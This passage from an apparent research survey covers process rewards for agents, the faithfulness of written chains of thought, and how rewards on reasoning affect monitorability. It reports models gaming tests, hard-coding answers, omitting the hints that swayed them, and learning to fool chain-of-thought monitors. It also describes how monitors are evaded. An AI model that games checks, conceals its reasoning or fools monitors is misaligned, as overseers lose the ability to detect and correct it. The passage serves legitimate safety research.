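The strongest current case for step rewards comes from agents, models that complete a task over many turns by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If an agent must get 50 turns right and succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it completes the task in about 8% of attempts. More than half of all groups of eight attempts would then contain no success and give GRPO no training signal. A reward for each turn could still distinguish an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that came nowhere close.

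Completions are a poor source of labels here. Labeling one 50-turn attempt with eight completions after each turn would mean running the software for 400 partial tasks. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls this approach unreliable, and infeasible for long, complex tasks.

Single steps are easier to grade in agent tasks than in mathematical reasoning, because the computer usually responds to each action. A failed command, for example, produces an error message that a grader can use as evidence. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents with a process reward model that judges each action several times, taking into account what happened next. The reward for the turn is the average of those judgements plus the outcome reward for the whole task. The paper reports that these step rewards helped on long tasks. It also cites a related system, RLAnything, in which combining step and outcome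 rewards consistently beat outcome rewards alone for coding, text games and operating a graphical interface.

*AttnSR* (2026) estimates which earlier steps mattered for the final response without a separate reward model. It uses the model's own attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of earlier text influences the next token. The steps that mattered get extra reward if the attempt went better than usual and a penalty if it went worse. On ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for simple science tasks, this improved performance at every checkpoint and required 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. The method is closer to dividing an outcome reward among steps than to grading each step, because no judge decides whether a step looks correct.

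Neither approach is clearly best for every model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, describes experiments in which smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, frequent rewards. Developers have also designed process rewards for particular kinds of work. SWE-TRACE, one of the survey's examples, scores software engineering steps against a written list of criteria.

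An agent's steps are mostly actions, so a developer can reward them without grading the chain of thought. The developer can show the grader each command and the computer's response but hide the reasoning that led to the command. If the grader also reads that reasoning, the model can earn reward by giving a good explanation for a bad action.

### Submitted proofs and private reasoning

Grading a proof is also easy to confuse with process supervision, because the final output is itself a series of steps. A proof often has no short answer to compare with a reference solution, so a grader has to read those steps. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, learned to write proofs with a reward from a second model that reads and scores each finished proof. The model writing the proof can try several approaches in its chain of thought, abandon most of them and submit a clean argument,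 and the grader need only read that argument.

A proof grader still has the weaknesses of any learned reward, since a proof can be persuasive and wrong. But the pressure to look convincing falls directly on text that the model wrote for a reader. The success of proof graders is therefore good evidence that language models can usefully judge mathematical steps, but little evidence about whether developers should reward the private reasoning behind those steps.

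The early experiments also resembled proof grading, because the models that Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues studied wrote a single worked solution with no separate private reasoning. The steps that people labelled were therefore also the answer that a user would read. A modern chain of thought is much longer and full of false starts, so labelling its steps is more expensive and less clearly useful.

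## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Labelling the steps in a chain of thought makes most sense if the model used them to reach its answer. Monitoring depends on a similar assumption, because reading the text helps only if it is related to what the model does. Some researchers think that advocates of either practice have misunderstood what the text is.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that a model's intermediate tokens improve its accuracy but don't explain its answers to anyone else. They reason that an outcome reward doesn't depend on whether the text makes sense, and that a model trained on human writing may produce phrases like "wait a minute" whatever is happening inside it. They say the same of DeepSeek's "aha moment", since all that changes after the model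 writes "aha" is that it has one more token to read. This argument overlooks that the computation that made "aha" likely could itself have detected a mistake, although the word alone doesn't show that it did.

### Mazes with the wrong workings

Long reasoning in English is hard to check for validity, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task where a program can check every step. The task was finding a route through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A*, a standard search algorithm, solves such mazes by repeatedly exploring the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by A*'s log of its search and a correct route, so the models learned to write a log and then a route. The checking program marked a log invalid if, for example, it contained a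 move into a wall.

The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and routes, but paired each maze with the log from a different maze. These swapped logs had the right format but no connection to the problem.

| Training mazes | Logs in training | Solved, same type of maze (%) | Solved, unfamiliar caves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
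| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| With random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| With random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Training the model to write a log greatly improved its accuracy, even when the logs described the wrong mazes. When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than its meaning.

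Outcome rewards didn't reliably make the logs more valid either. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model trained on random-wall mazes with correct logs solved 89.1% of mazes of that type, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, validity rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%.

This is strong evidence that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but weaker evidence about the reasoning that large language models write. The maze models had never read any language, and imitation training forced them to produce logs in a set format. A reasoning model starts with the ordinary meanings of words, and reinforcement learning favours whatever reasoning leads to right answers. Wei and colleagues' row of dots didn't help their model, although nobody had trained it to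 use dots.

The sceptics do have some results from language models. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, and Kambhampati and colleagues report a question-answering experiment in which training on incorrect reasoning with correct answers beat training on correct reasoning. But people supplied the bad reasoning in these experiments too. The results show what a model can learn from, but are weaker evidence of what it writes when nobody has tampered with its examples.

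*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position that fits this evidence better. It argues that reasoning tokens play an important part in producing the answer, and that people can sometimes read them as logical steps, but that they do not faithfully explain the computation.

Readers may not distinguish a model's written reasoning from the process that produced its answer. In a user study that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who couldn't check the answers themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it.

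### Whether models admit to using a hint

Experiments on faithfulness go back to two papers from 2023. Turpin and colleagues compared similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning itself, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks.

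Anthropic researchers adapted the first approach to reasoning models in April 2025. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The six types of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and code that appeared to grade the answer.

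*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models and found that Claude acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief. Outcome-based reinforcement learning raised the rate of acknowledgement modestly at first, but the improvement levelled off.

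The Anthropic team also studied reward hacking, using reinforcement learning that made a model exploit hints more often. The model still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Young concludes that outcome training actively separates behaviour from stated reasoning. This claim goes further than the evidence, because a low rate would also be expected if the reward gave the model no reason to mention the hints.

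Young tested 12 models available through early 2026, on 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases where a text hint had changed the answer. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation, but the type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claims | Reasoning that acknowledged it (%) |
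|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4 |

The models were more open about cheating than about social pressure, which is fairly encouraging for monitoring misconduct but discouraging for detecting flattery.

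These percentages also depend heavily on how the researcher defines an acknowledgement. For the table, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method accepted any matching keyword and asked a panel of models about the remaining cases, which raised the figure for the professor's hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion. The keyword method counts that as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 may not. R1 scored 74.8% in the table and 39% in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

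The models' final answers revealed even less than their reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both for hint-related words. When a model followed a misleading hint, these words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A monitor that reads only the answer would therefore miss most of what the reasoning reveals.

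### Mixed languages and strange words

A chain of thought can also be hard to read without misrepresenting anything. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the base model's multilingual training. DeepSeek discouraged mixing in R1 with a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reward made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

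The language switching may therefore have been useful. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, a model allowed to mix English and Chinese was significantly more accurate than the same model confined to one language. Part of this gap could arise because blocking words the model would otherwise choose is itself disruptive. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that models mostly mix languages more on harder tasks, which is consistent with mixing being helpful but doesn't prove it. A monitor that knows both languages can still read the mixed text.

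OpenAI's o3, a harder case, produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about why. One suggests that the model's language drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing normally. Another, who worked on o3's anti-scheming tests, says that the repetitive loops came mostly from safety training after the main reinforcement learning, and that before the safety training, words had already taken on new meanings but the text was much less repetitive. If so, the loops are unlikely to be an efficient private language that the model discovered while learning to solve problems.

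Odd text kept appearing after o3. The same discussion quotes an evaluation by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The evaluation found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. These words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, but they were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into loops.

One widely discussed paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that R1's reasoning was often unreadable as well. The blogger nostalgebraist doubted this and, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the paper's code with R1 hosted by a different company. The share of responses scoring 7 or more for illegibility fell from 20.3% to zero, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, the error rate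 fell from 78% to 48%.

The paper's author accepted that a faulty setup had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. But the author pointed out that gibberish might help a model somewhat, even if clear reasoning would help it more. Nostalgebraist hadn't tested this by removing the gibberish. R1's apparent private language was largely the result of a hosting problem, but it is still unclear whether unreadable passages help a model reach its answers.

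Training on correct answers alone may still make reasoning slightly less clear. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), this training lowered an automated legibility score by an average of 2.1 points.

### Informative without being complete

People who want to monitor reasoning can reasonably answer much of this evidence by saying that they don't need a complete account of the computation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Strictly speaking, its chain of thought is unfaithful, but any monitor that can multiply 2 by 2 can follow the calculation.

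Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a related criticism of the hint tests. They argue that a network's computation is spread across many parts, so describing it as a sequence of steps inevitably leaves things out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains that the hint tests labelled unfaithful were faithful by other measures. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help a monitor if the chain omits the detail that matters.

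A better test is whether models leave out things they had to work out in writing. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines this using mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, each with a clue to the answer. Guessing was impractical because the problems weren't multiple-choice. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as solving a brainteaser and adding four. METR measured how often a model could decode each clue without writing any reasoning.

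In 21,272 attempts with clues that the models couldn't use without reasoning, METR found only three where a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for decoding it. This standard is looser than Anthropic's. If the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR wouldn't count this among the three because the calculation is visible, even though the model lied about its source.

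METR also had o3 read the reasoning and answer without seeing the clue. It detected clue use 99.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clues needed no written reasoning. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues, so METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use them. That prompt may have made them more likely to discuss the clues, although METR found similar results when it asked models to obscure their reasoning.

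Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without their written reasoning showing it, but this was rare with hints that required computation. These results support the necessity argument for monitoring, but the argument still has the weakness that a harmful decision may itself be simple.

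### OpenAI's monitorability tests

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured how much a monitor can learn across a much wider range of tasks. Their suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and they fall into three groups:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the model.
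- Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor should be able to find one of those routes in its reasoning.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated. Some involve impossible coding tasks, where passing the tests proves that the model tampered with them.

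The main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs. A monitor catches 16 of the 20 and clears 76 of the 80 honest runs, so it scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flipping a coin would score 0.25. A monitor that never flags anything would judge 80 of the 100 runs correctly but score zero.

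The score doesn't depend on how often a model cheats, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many alarms are false. If the model cheated in only 1% of 10,000 runs, the same monitor would raise 80 true alarms and 495 false ones.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell whether a hint caused any particular answer. Suppose a model guesses among four options without a hint, and with one follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. It will choose the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. From those two figures, a researcher can infer that the hint caused at least 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. The true share is 80/85, or 94%. The adjusted measure can therefore be too generous, because a monitor that flags only 71% of the hinted answers gets full credit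 for catching cases.

In nearly every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only the actions and final answer. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore get similar ability and easier monitoring by running a smaller model with more reasoning, though this takes more computing. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped. Most of that benefit came from the reasoning behind the reply, which was more informative than the reply itself, much as in Young's comparison of reasoning and answers.

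OpenAI reports very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a model changes its moral judgement to please the user. The models Young tested also tended not to mention a professor's opinion in their reasoning. Monitorability was low too on a set of tasks with broken tools, where some models falsely claimed to have finished. Making that claim takes almost no reasoning, so the written reasoning may contain nothing for a monitor to find.

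Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It rose early in training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through the Codex run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. In April 2026, they attributed an apparent sharp decline in monitorability late in o3's training, on one test of deliberate underperformance, to statistical noise. By that stage of training, the model was hardly underperforming on purpose, so there was almost nothing to detect.

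Two training runs are a small sample, and all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the company's own style of reasoning. The results still show that reasoning can stay informative after large amounts of outcome training. This may not hold for later models, and OpenAI has since reported lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

### Training on reasoning that may not explain the answer

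Written reasoning can be informative enough for a monitor and still be poor training data. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Helpful hints lead to right answers, so rejection sampling here would mostly keep solutions that used a hint without mentioning it. Training on them would have the same drawback as training on STaR's hinted examples.

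Training a model on reasoning that explains its answers badly may not reduce its accuracy. Kambhampati and colleagues report that R1's long traces were better for training smaller models than other traces were, even though users rated R1's the least interpretable. A developer who wants only right answers can reasonably train on such text, but copying successful reasoning may not help a developer who also wants to know how the model reached its answers.

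Grading the text has a similar problem, because the grader sees only what the model wrote. In the earlier example, where the user noted that B looks right, a grader looking for sound steps would prefer the derivation to an honest admission that the model chose B because of the note. A more accurate grader wouldn't solve this, since every step of the derivation may be correct. To reward the admission instead, the developer would need evidence of what influenced the model, for example from running the question again without the note.

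The sceptics and the supporters of monitoring therefore both have reasons not to reward reasoning for looking good, but they disagree about what to do instead. Kambhampati and colleagues would optimise the tokens purely for accuracy, even if they stopped resembling language, and base trust on checking the solution. That works for a maze, where a program can verify the route. It works much less well for a large program that passes all its tests but contains a deliberate flaw, the kind of case where readable reasoning would be most useful to a monitor.

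## Which rewards on reasoning make it less informative, and which make it more so

A model can change its words without changing its behaviour, so a developer who rewards it for honest, readable reasoning may not get honest reasoning. OpenAI's notice of May 2026, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, warns that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to leave them out of its reasoning while it still misbehaves.

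Grading a chain of thought doesn't always make it less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run where pressure on the reasoning raised the share of silent cheating from 11.2% to 36.4%. But OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability after accidentally grading reasoning.

### When two rewards conflict

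Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind offered an explanation for the mixed results in 2026. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the chain of thought:

$$R(c,y) = R_{\text{output}}(y) + R_{\text{reasoning}}(c)$$

A model earns more output reward by carrying out a computation that leads to a high-scoring answer, but it can earn more reasoning reward just by writing different words. Language models tend to write down the important steps of their computation, so the effect of a reasoning reward depends on whether the words it favors can still describe the computation that leads to a high-scoring answer.

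A reward on the reasoning conflicts with the reward on the answer if no text can score well on the first while showing the reasoning that earns the second. If some text can do both, the rewards are orthogonal. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, because a model that plans to tamper with the tests can state its plan in capitals. The rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model do computation that also improves its answers. A reward for correct mathematical steps might have this effect. The DeepMind researchers predict that reasoning becomes less transparent only when the rewards conflict.

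The same penalty can therefore be harmless on one task and damaging on another. Suppose a developer penalises any mention of altering the tests. If the model has no way to alter them, honest work earns the most output reward and the model can describe it freely. If altering them is the easiest way to pass, the rewards conflict. To classify a pair of rewards in advance, the developer has to know every way of scoring well on the task, including ways that exploit unnoticed flaws, which is hard to do for a large collection of coding tasks.

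### Tracking a coin in fewer words

In one test of this idea, the researchers had the model follow a series of coin flips and give the coin's final state, while a monitor looked for reasoning about coins. In this task, a length penalty on the reasoning conflicted with the output reward, even though a program can apply such a penalty without evaluating what the reasoning says.

To see why, suppose a coin starts heads up and six people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. A model might write a sentence for each person, such as "Ana flips the coin, so it is now tails" and "Ben leaves it, so it stays tails". A mild length penalty would remove the padding and leave "coin: heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads". A harsher one might leave only "0110110".

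The digits contain every step, and changing one could change the answer, but the same digits could equally describe a light switch. The penalty led the model to use abbreviations that left it ambiguous what the model was reasoning about. A monitor that had read the question could probably guess in a case this simple, but guessing would be harder in a long task with many things to track.

The other task involved code with a backdoor (a deliberately hidden flaw), and the monitor looked for reasoning about it. On both tasks, monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. The researchers had expected aligned rewards to improve monitorability, so the result for those rewards was weaker than predicted.

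Conflicting rewards were also significantly harder to optimise, because the models had a strong tendency to reason openly that took a lot of optimisation pressure to overcome. This may be why some earlier experiments found no concealment even where it would have earned more reward. If so, those experiments are only weak evidence that the much longer training runs used for commercial models won't lead to concealment.

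The experiments covered only two tasks, and some used in-context reinforcement learning, in which the model sees its past attempts and their rewards in the prompt but its parameters don't change. The framework also assumes that the important computation happens in the written reasoning, so it barely applies to harmful decisions that a model can make without writing anything.

### Length penalties on a larger model

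Shorter reasoning costs less to run, so developers have a commercial reason to penalise length. Bakker and Anwar measured the effect of a length penalty, applied only to correct answers, on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A judge model scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Bakker and Anwar then took the square root of the product of the two scores, so complete but barely readable reasoning, with 4 for coverage and 1 for legibility, gets 2.

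| Test questions | Before the penalty | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the average chain of thought shrank from about 71 sentences to 24, while a judge's score for how completely the reasoning explained the answer fell by only 8%. Much of the deleted text was evidently unnecessary. But these exam questions gave the model little reason to misbehave, and the score didn't measure whether a monitor would catch a model cheating.

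### Keeping R1 in one language

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for legible reasoning with a language-consistency reward, which equalled the share of words in the target language. A 2,000-word solution with 100 words in the wrong language would earn 0.95. When every attempt at an easy question is correct and the attempts differ only in their language reward, GRPO can magnify this small difference, as it magnified the deduction for "I'll just guess".

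In the DeepMind researchers' terms, this reward is nearly orthogonal, because a model can describe almost any plan in English, including a plan to cheat. DeepSeek reported a slight loss of performance, which suggests that the reward conflicted somewhat with the wording that worked best. The result is encouraging for rewards on form, but it concerns only legibility.

R1's harmlessness grader, which also scored the reasoning, is riskier. It is compatible with output rewards that favour harmless answers, but it conflicts with them if some task rewards a harmful shortcut. The model can then earn more reward by taking the shortcut and writing innocuous reasoning.

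A less obvious pressure on wording comes from the KL penalty, the restraint on drifting from an earlier version of the model that DeepSeek also used for R1-Zero. It usually covers the reasoning tokens as well as the answer. Suppose the earlier version would write "I'll edit the tests" at some point with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the model in training now writes it half the time. That sentence contributes a penalty proportional to

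$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.0001} \approx 8.5$$

while a sentence that both versions write equally often contributes nothing.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, saw a difference of this kind between two training runs in which the model learned to cheat on coding tasks despite instructions not to. Its reasoning was unfaithful in the run with a KL penalty but faithful in the run without one. With only two runs, the difference could be due to chance, but it would matter if it is real, because many developers use this penalty without thinking of it as a grade on the reasoning.

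### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Most of these rewards either damage the reasoning or leave it about as informative as before. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried to make it more informative by rewarding mutual information. This is a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, it is how much the chain of thought reveals about the output beyond what the question already shows:

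$$I(y;c \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y \mid x,c)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If an output is equally probable after every chain of thought, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the reasoning provides no information about the output.

Calculating $p(y \mid x)$ exactly would mean adding up every chain of thought the model could write. The researchers instead average over the $n$ attempts that GRPO already makes at each question. The reward for attempt $i$ is

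$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log p(y_i \mid x,c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x,c_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output, which stops longer outputs from earning more just for being long.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question. The first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought, but only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 after the other three. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward would be zero.

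The model computes every probability in this formula. No monitor reads the reasoning, so the model has no particular monitor to fool, and nobody has to label any output as good or bad. The method still grades the chain of thought, because the reward depends on the chain's content. A strict rule against such grading would forbid the method, even though the method is meant to protect monitoring.

Rewarding the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly requires labels, and the developer has to know in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to look for. Bakker and Anwar also report that earlier attempts at this produced limited and inconsistent gains.

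### Information a monitor can't use

Reasoning can reveal a lot about the output and nothing about misbehaviour. Let $b$ be the fact a developer wants to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Anwar and colleagues show that the information splits into two parts:

$$I(y;c \mid x) = I(b;c \mid x) + I(y;c \mid x,b)$$

Reasoning could give every variable name in a program but omit that the program has the test answers hard-coded. This would make the output much easier to predict, but all of that information belongs to the last term. Training could therefore raise the total without helping a monitor.

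They also prove that an ideal monitor that reads the reasoning can be more accurate than an ideal monitor that reads only the question by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(b;c \mid x)}$$

If the reasoning carries 0.02 units of information about cheating, measured with natural logarithms, the improvement can't exceed 20 percentage points. A real monitor may improve much less, because the information could be in a form it can't read. Mutual information is therefore necessary for reasoning to help a monitor, but not sufficient.

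The method helped in practice. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems, using a checker deliberately flawed to accept any negative number. The reward also depended on a monitor's verdict on the reasoning. The model learned to fool the monitor, but adding the mutual-information reward made it cheat less and reason more openly. This new reward could preserve monitorability just as well as one that used the correct labels.

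### Repairing reasoning after the damage

In October 2026, Bakker and Anwar turned the idea into a separate stage of training, with no task reward and no monitor. They concentrated on the least informative chains of thought, because some can reveal nothing even when the average is good. They also limited how much the output following a given chain of thought could change. Without this limit, a model could earn the reward by inventing a private code in which "hello" means one program and "goodbye" another.

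They tried this training on three models with damaged reasoning, starting with the GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to be brief. On GPQA-Diamond, the training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length, but on AIME it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. Rewarding longer reasoning was competitive for this model, so this is the least impressive of the three results.

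The second model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, while its reasoning concealed the problem.

| Further training | Programs that cheated (%) | Correct programs (%) | Cheating the monitor caught (%) | Other programs wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
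| Mutual information, with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Mutual information, without the limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |

Before this training, roughly 85 of every 100 programs contained undetected cheating, compared with roughly 17 afterwards. Most of the improvement came from less cheating, although nothing in the reward favoured honesty. The starting model had often described a general solution and then written a program with the test answers built in, so its reasoning did not reliably reflect its output. It could correct the mismatch by admitting what it was going to do or by writing the program it had described, and it mostly moved towards reasoning that already led to correct code. On a task that was harder to do honestly, the same reward might produce a model that cheats openly, which would make the cheating easier to monitor but do little to reduce it.

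The third model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers and hide its reasons. Its rate of denial fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, still far above the original GPT-OSS-120B's rate of less than 1%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

The training also helped where nobody had damaged the reasoning first. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, by having a monitor predict from partial reasoning whether the reply would be unsafe. The monitor's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and by about five points on two similar tests. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. The reasoning became shorter on all three tests, so the monitor wasn't just benefiting from more text.

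Results were much less clear on Scruples, the moral-judgement test where OpenAI had found very low monitorability. In tests with a cue pushing GPT-OSS-20B towards one answer, the share of chains containing a passage that affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the margins of error overlap.

One way to earn this reward is to copy the answer into the reasoning. Bakker and Anwar removed the copied answers they could detect, and the gains hardly changed. They don't yet know whether the gains would persist with further training or in a model that was actively trying to evade monitoring. Extending the method to agents would also take a lot of compute, because it has to score alternative continuations of long tasks.

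More capable models may be harder to repair this way. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that models that predict text better in their first phase of training can reason better without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. The coding model had only 7 billion parameters, and the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of its cheating after training.

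### Using a detector without putting it in the reward

Penalising a model during training for the cheating a detector catches teaches it to cheat in ways the detector misses, even if the detector is reasonably good. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a very simple example. A small model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and is mistakenly rewarded for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The detector recognises all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised the words it caught, the model consistently wrote "indeed".

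Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and uses the detector to decide which parameters should learn from each attempt:

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two new sets of neurons, called the retain and forget adapters.
2. When the detector flags an attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength.
3. When the detector doesn't flag an attempt, both adapters learn from it.
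4. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and, ideally, the cheating with it.

The researchers also train the retain adapter alone on some tasks, so that the model still works after the deletion.

In a test of GRAFT, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned both its solution and the code that tested it, so it could cheat by changing the test or substituting an easier puzzle. The detector recognised only a test that always passed. With an ordinary penalty, the model stopped using that trick and instead removed one of the puzzle's rules in about 26% of attempts, so a developer relying on the detector would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the detectable trick appeared in up to 38% of attempts during training, but all forms of cheating fell to nearly zero after the deletion. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, the finished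 model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

GRAFT probably worked on the undetectable tricks here because the model was already earning full reward with the detectable one, so it had little to gain from discovering another. This wouldn't help with a trick the model used from the beginning. The researchers suggest two other ways the forget adapter might keep such tricks out of the retained parameters, but they say their evidence for both is limited.

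Hu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that they tested only small models and simple monitors. Their reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and detectors that followed fixed rules, and they chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail. In a larger experiment, they trained Qwen3-32B to imitate coding solutions, half of which cheated. When told to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, GRAFT had no clear advantage. The experiment used one training run per method and 99 tasks.

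GRAFT targets cheating, but it could be undermined by a detector that reads the chain of thought. Such a detector would flag attempts in which the model admitted to cheating in its reasoning, but might miss those in which it cheated silently. Both adapters would then learn from the missed attempts. The reward wouldn't favour silence, but the retained parameters could still learn more from silent cheating than from open cheating, much as a model does when a developer filters its training examples.

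## What happened when laboratories graded reasoning by accident

Most experiments that deliberately grade a model's reasoning use small models or short training runs, and developers are unlikely to repeat them on their best models. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both graded the reasoning of leading models by mistake, released those models, and then tried to work out how much harm the grading had done.

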